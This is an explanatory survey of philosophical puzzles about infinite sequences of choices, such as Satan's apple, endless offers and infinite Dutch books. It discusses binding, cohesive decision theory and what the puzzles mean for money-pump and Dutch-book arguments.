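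Even if she can't bind herself, her present choice may influence her later ones. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. Then she should refuse it, because 0 is better than −9. Satan's argument holds her later choices fixed, but she has no reason to do that if they depend on what she does now.

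With Meacham's numbers, even a weak influence can be enough to justify refusing a piece. Leaving aside any effect on how much other apple she eats, Eve should refuse piece 1 if taking it would raise the chance of expulsion by more than 1 in 20, since a 1 in 20 chance of losing 10 cancels the 1/2 she gains from the piece. Piece 10 is worth only 1/1,024, so an increase of 1 in 10,000 would be enough for her to refuse it.

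The hard case arises when Eve is always certain that her present choice does not influence her later ones. She may then treat those choices as fixed, and each piece is worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is therefore rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled from the Garden.

Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't save her. When piece 1,000,001 arrives, she can go back on the plan, and she has the same reason to take that piece as she had to take the others.

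Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time and might say "0" forever. But if he can form an intention to keep saying "1", and doing so would make him more likely to say it, he would be irrational not to. Unlike Eve, Fred never gets a reason to abandon his intention.

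The agent with the bills is in Fred's position if he knows that the offers never stop and cares only about how many bills he ends with. Then he may only need to form the intention to always take option 1, because no offer gives him a reason to drop it. If the offers might stop, as in the 1999 story, he is in Eve's position.

### The advisors in their cubicles

To make their verdict on Eve easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisors who care only about her interests. They sit in separate cubicles and decide at the same time, each about one piece. Advisor 37 knows that he can't affect what the others do, and that whatever they choose, Eve is better off if he tells her to take piece 37. Every other advisor can reason in the same way, so together they get her expelled, although none of them could have given her better advice.

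Causal and evidential decision theory differ on this case. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. If advisor 37 thinks that the others are similar to him, refusing his piece would make him more confident that they are refusing theirs. Evidential decision theorists count this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not.

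This advice follows from evidential decision theory only if one choice is evidence about the others. Meacham stipulates that Eve regards her choices as causally and evidentially independent, and she then ends in the same disaster whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory.

The cubicles make the verdict more plausible for a group of advisors, but it's less clear that they do so for Eve. The advisors are strangers who can't communicate, while Eve remembers what she decided and why. If she can't use these memories, her later selves are as far beyond her control as the people in the other cubicles. Someone who rejects the verdict will find that hard to believe about a single person.

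The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a strong influence on later choices may not be enough. Suppose Eve's refusal of piece 1 leaves her only a 1 in 10 million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. She should expect to take about one in every 10 million pieces, and because there are infinitely many pieces, with probability 1 she takes infinitely many and has to leave the Garden. Binding fails in the same way if it leaves a small constant chance of taking each piece.

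To be safe, Eve needs her chance of a lapse to shrink fast enough from piece to piece. If it halves with each piece, for example, the chances have a finite sum, and with probability 1 she lapses only finitely often. Dreier's point also applies to the bills. In an endless game, an agent who intends always to take option 1 but has a fixed chance of taking option 2 by accident will almost certainly end with nothing.

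### Meacham's objection to binding

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve's ruin shows any fault in her reasoning or in decision theory. In their view, rational agents do badly in some situations because they can't bind themselves. Meacham attributes to them a general "Binding Principle", which he says they confirmed in correspondence. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

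Meacham first distinguishes two things that being able to bind oneself could mean. The agent could have extra acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some plan, or she could have the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the extra acts, because willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. She couldn't refuse piece 1,000,001 without violating the theory.

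But if binding means having extra acts, an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem. Meacham thinks her success there is irrelevant to whether the theory gives good advice to an Eve who has only the original choices. He compares the Binding Principle with a defence of causal decision theory in a case where Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. The man would have an even chance of survival if he could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, but this doesn't help a man without such a coin decide where to go.

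Meacham also argues that the principle would have awkward results elsewhere, as in Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if she expects the agent to take that box and leave a second, which contains a thousand. Evidential decision theorists take only the first box and usually get the million, while causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change the contents, and usually get only the thousand.

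Arntzenius replied in 2008 with a case in which evidential decision theorists do worse. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. An evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because if he is going to win he would rather win $2 than $1, and if he is going to lose he would rather lose $1 than $2. On average, he loses $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist always backs the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

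If the evidential decision theorist could bind himself before hearing the predictions, he would commit to betting on the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle his losses would not count against his theory. Binding doesn't help the causal decision theorist in the same way if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made her prediction before he was born. Using the principle to excuse Eve's ruin would therefore weaken a defence of causal decision theory that Arntzenius put forward.

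Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding the agent. He then describes a theory that could avoid it, "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to act on the plan that looks best given her initial beliefs and preferences. This is in effect the plan she would have bound herself to if she could. The theory permits Eve to stop after a finite number of pieces, even if nothing binds her to do so. Meacham notes that the rules proposed by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen require her to stop if she has planned or committed herself to stopping.

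This is a good reply to the claim that an unbound Eve has no rational way to stay in the Garden, but cohesive decision theory has problems too. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. She should stay at home according to standard decision theory, which accounts for the likely lapse.

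Cohesive decision theory also has a problem in the worked example with the bills. Suppose the agent initially plans to take option 2 three times and option 1 from then on. The theory allows him to keep to this plan. If he does, he turns down thirty extra dollars at the fourth offer, although he knows that by taking them this once he would lose nothing of value if the game never ends and would be better off if it does.

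## What does the puzzle imply for principles of rational choice?

The puzzle casts doubt on the natural principle that a series of choices is rational if every choice in it is. The agent with the bills can defend each choice of option 2, but not the result of all of them together. One response is to call the series irrational even though no single choice in it is irrational.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms that apply only to whole series of choices. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm about the overall pattern would give them no motive to act differently at any point. On their view, an agent whose individual choices are all perfectly rational violates no norm of decision theory.

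This principle explains their verdict on Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. If he can form the intention to keep saying "1" but doesn't, his mistake is that one decision at the start. If he can't form such intentions, or forms one and by bad luck says "0" every time, he misses the prize without ever choosing irrationally.

Someone who accepts norms for whole series of choices can say instead that Fred's string of zeros is irrational even though no single zero in it is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues credit an analysis of this kind to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who applied it in 1999 to a game in which a player has imperfect recall.

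This view has some appeal in Fred's case, because he never loses anything by saying "1". But it is hard to say when he breaks the norm. After any finite number of zeros he can still win by saying "1" from then on, so nobody could tell him during the game that he had already broken it. A norm against ending in ruin would be much more demanding for Eve, who would have to refuse infinitely many pieces of Satan's apple, each of which she has a reason to take.

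### A rule that nobody can follow every day

In 2011 the philosopher Andrew Bacon published a puzzle in which the agent can't even make the rational choice every time. His later paper *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* has a version that needs no supertask. In it, time has no beginning, and every day a man chooses whether to press a button. The first press gives him a chocolate, and any later press gives him a painful zap. So it seems he should press the button if and only if he has never pressed it before.

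He can follow this rule on any given day, but not on every day. Suppose he follows it every day and presses the button today. Then he has never pressed it before. But that was also true yesterday, so he should have pressed it then. If he instead never presses it, he should have pressed it every day.

He breaks the rule infinitely often whatever he does. If he presses the button for the first time on some day, he broke the rule on every earlier day. If he presses it but there is no first time, every press comes after another one, so every press breaks the rule and he never gets a chocolate. If he never presses it, he breaks the rule every day.

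The dollar puzzle has a first offer and no last one, so the agent can take option 2 every time. Each choice is defensible, yet he ends with nothing. The man with the button, by contrast, has no first day, and he can't follow his rule every day. He need not come to any harm, since he can press once and enjoy his chocolate, but if rationality requires him to follow the rule, he can't avoid being irrational on some days.

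One might doubt that rationality requires this. Someone who knows that he will press the button next Tuesday, and at no other time, has little reason to press it today unless he wants his chocolate sooner.

### Why exploitation is a test of rationality

Barrett and Arntzenius listed "Dutch book" among the keywords of their 1999 paper. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. He will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

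A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than at the start, even though the agent prefers to make each one. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from 1955 about a man offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

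Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that credences, or degrees of belief, should obey the laws of probability. They use money pumps to argue that preferences should be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Rabinowicz's *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints*, the exploiter is a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. Anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent, but if the bookie has no such advantage, the fault seems to lie in the agent's own beliefs or preferences.

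The infinite puzzles cast doubt on this test. The man with the roubles loses a million dollars although he simply prefers more money to less.

### McGee's airtight Dutch book

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described an "airtight" Dutch book against agents whose utilities have no upper limit. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, a man called Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before he does, he offers Bill infinitely many bets, of which these are the first four:

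| Bet | Bill gains | Bill loses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $4 if it first comes on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $10 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | $22 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

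A bet is void in all other cases. Each gain is twice the previous gain plus $3, and each loss is twice the previous loss plus $2.

The probability that tails never comes is zero, so bet 1 has an expected gain of half of $3, or $1.50. Bet 2 offers a 1/4 chance of winning $9 and a 1/2 chance of losing $4, so its expected gain is $2.25 − $2 = $0.25. For bet 3, the expected gain is $2.625 − $2.50 = $0.125. From bet 2 onwards, bet n has an expected gain of 1/2ⁿ dollars, so every bet is favourable.

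Bill accepts all the bets. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. Whichever toss it comes on, he wins one bet and loses $1 more than that on the next. If tails never comes, he loses $1 on bet 1. Bill therefore loses $1 however the coin lands, so Ivan can collect the dollar without tossing it.

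The expected gains of the separate bets add up to $2, but Bill is certain to lose $1. Suppose he takes only the first ten bets. He has a 511/512 chance of losing $1, a 1/1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and a 1/1,024 chance of breaking even, for an average gain of just under $2. Each further bet roughly doubles the large prize and halves his chance of winning it, so the average stays close to $2, but if he takes every bet, there is no large prize to win.

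Bill has no best set of bets to accept. Accepting any finite number of bets, starting from the first, is better than accepting none, but accepting none is better than accepting all of them. Some infinite sets, such as the odd-numbered bets, have no expected value because the sum that would define it does not converge.

### What an infinite Dutch book can show

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, the best argument for counting a Dutch book against the person who accepts it is that his judgements conflict. Anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the package favourable, even if he can also work out that it guarantees a loss.

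This is convincing for a finite package if "favourable" means that adding the bet improves the agent's prospects whatever other bets he accepts. He can add the bets one at a time, and since each one improves his prospects, the whole package does too. The argument can't be completed for an infinite package, because there is no last bet. Eve judges each piece of apple favourable in the same sense, but this doesn't commit her to wanting them all. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that accepting a Dutch book of infinitely many bets is no sign of irrationality, even if accepting a finite one is.

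If they are right, there is less reason to hold that a rational agent's utility must have an upper bound. A bound would protect Bill, because a large enough gain would no longer be worth twice as much to him as a loss of half the size, and he could refuse the later bets. But Arntzenius and colleagues think that some unbounded preferences are coherent. Their example is Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small the chance, if the number of extra years was large enough.

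They also argue that bounded utility wouldn't remove the oddity. Ivan could divide bet 2 among four people, each of whom risks $1 to win $2.25, and divide the later bets among other people in the same way. Each of them has a favourable bet even if their utility is bounded, yet Ivan is still certain to make a dollar. Something similar can happen without gambling. If infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from 0, and friend 1 hands $1 to friend 0, friend 2 hands $2 to friend 1, and so on, everyone ends up a dollar richer.

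Dutch books are also used to argue for countable additivity, the rule that if infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. If each planet had the same ordinary positive probability, the total would be more than 1, so Gabriel gives each an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number.

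For each planet n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that costs him $2 if God picks that planet and pays him 1/2ⁿ dollars otherwise. Each bet seems favourable, but if he accepts them all, he loses $2 on one and wins a total of less than $1 on the others. Arntzenius and colleagues advise him to accept some large finite number of bets and keep his credences. Ten bets would earn him about a dollar unless God picked one of those ten planets. There are still other arguments for countable additivity, since it follows from natural continuity principles and makes probability theory easier to work with.

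*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that unbounded utility can also cause trouble when an agent makes only two choices. Lin values money in proportion to its amount. She owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, although it is certain to pay a finite sum. A stranger offers to swap it for a similar ticket, based on a different coin, plus $100. The return trip to make the swap costs $50, so Lin goes.

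On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket turned out to be worth $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than have $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid. If she had foreseen this, she could have stayed at home. But Russell and Isaacs give a variant in which foresight leads her to pay $50 to avoid a meeting that she could have attended without trading.

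The point about infinite packages doesn't help Lin. In a similar two-round game, Arntzenius and colleagues find no fault with either choice and blame the loss on the agent's inability to control her later self. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence has nothing to do with infinity and would equally undermine arguments about finite series of choices. This seems right, and it means the 2004 conclusion is too broad. It holds for infinite packages of bets, but the usual arguments still apply to a few choices among gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The constraint Russell and Isaacs draw from Lin's case is somewhat weaker than bounded utility, and allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others.

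### Better and better plans

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the structure these puzzles share "discontinuity at infinity". An infinite sequence of choices approaches a limit, but the utility of the limiting choice is far below the value the utilities approach. In the example with the bills, plans that begin with more uses of option 2 are better and match "always option 2" at more offers, but "always option 2" is far worse.

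They compare this with intransitive preferences, which can lead an agent from A to B to C and back to A. Eve's preferences are transitive, but an infinite series of improvements can still bring her back to where she began. Suppose she starts with the plan of taking every piece, which is worth −9 on Meacham's numbers. She prefers the plan of taking only piece 1, which is worth 1/2. She likes taking pieces 1 and 2 even better, pieces 1 to 3 better still, and so on. After infinitely many such changes, her plan again includes every piece.

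An exploiter could charge Eve for each change. If he takes half of what she gains each time, she pays 4.75 units of utility for the first change, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on. She pays 5 units in total and returns to a plan worth −9.

Eve might solve the problem by revising her credences about her own choices while she deliberates. Suppose she takes the pieces in order until she refuses one. For each piece, she has a credence that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. She raises that credence when taking the piece looks better and lowers it when refusing looks better. One might hope that her credences would reach an equilibrium, where they stop changing, and that some intermediate credences would lead her to stop in time.

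Bartha and colleagues prove that every equilibrium credence is 0 or 1. The proof depends on the sum of the amounts by which Eve's credences fall short of 1. If the sum is infinite, she gives probability 0 to taking all the pieces, so taking each piece looks better and any intermediate credence rises. If the sum is finite, the further along she imagines being, the more confident she is that she will take everything. Beyond some piece, refusing looks better and any credence below 1 falls. Once all the later credences are 1, any intermediate credence about an earlier piece also has to change.

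Credences of exactly 0 or 1 never change under this rule. So if Eve starts out certain that she will take every piece, she is in equilibrium, even though refusing looks better to her each time. This equilibrium results from her initial certainty and hardly gives her a reason to take the pieces.

Bartha and colleagues conclude that if binding, deliberation and the other proposed solutions to the puzzles fail, then money-pump arguments are invalid, because an agent can be vulnerable to a money pump without any obvious defect in her preferences. A defender of these arguments could limit them to finite series of trades. The limit wouldn't be arbitrary, since the professor's preferences lead him back to his original contract in three steps, while Eve doesn't return to her original plan at any finite step.

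### Do these arguments prove too much?

Martin Peterson raises a similar worry in *Do pragmatic arguments show too much?* (2016). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that accepting a principle that follows from maximising expected utility leaves an agent no better off pragmatically than rejecting it. If agents who accept the principle can also face a sure loss, avoiding such losses is no reason to accept it.

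Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, replies to Peterson's case of Jacob, who loses his stake with probability 1 if he keeps betting forever. Bales argues that decision theory doesn't lead Jacob knowingly into ruin if refusing a bet would end the series. If Jacob is certain that he would accept every later bet, decision theory requires him to refuse the current one. If he isn't certain, he doesn't foresee the loss.

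Gustafsson gives a related defence of money-pump arguments. An exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an infinite series of trades. The agent may stop at any point and keep what he has, but if he accepts every trade he must return all the money and pay a fee. Suppose rationality required him to accept every trade. At the first trade he could then predict that he would accept all the others, so he would be choosing between keeping what he started with and paying a fee. He should therefore refuse the first trade, which contradicts the supposition.

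Gustafsson presents this as an answer to the 2004 claim that an agent who can't bind himself or influence his later choices must accept every offer. But in his example a single refusal ends the series, whereas Eve can refuse piece 1 and still face all the other pieces, and the agent with the bills can take option 1 once and still face infinitely many offers. If they predict that they will accept all the later offers, refusing the present one doesn't help them. The proof therefore works for money pumps that a single refusal ends, but it doesn't apply to these two puzzles.

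Even with an exit, it is unclear when the agent should leave. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the first profitable trade. Any plan to stop later would set an arbitrary number of trades, which the agent would have no reason to respect when he reached it. He could instead use a randomizing device that gives him a small, fixed probability of stopping at each trade. He would then be sure to stop eventually, provided that he obeyed the result rather than randomizing again.

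An agent who refuses the first trade gives up money he could certainly have had. Gustafsson accepts this because he counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, and an agent is exploited when he pays for something he could have kept for free. Bales sees no reason to treat a loss from the starting point as worse than missing an equally large gain, and attributes the distinction to a human bias towards the status quo. He holds that if a series of choices is irrational whenever a better one was available, then every series open to Eve is irrational, including those in which she eats almost the whole apple and stays in the Garden.
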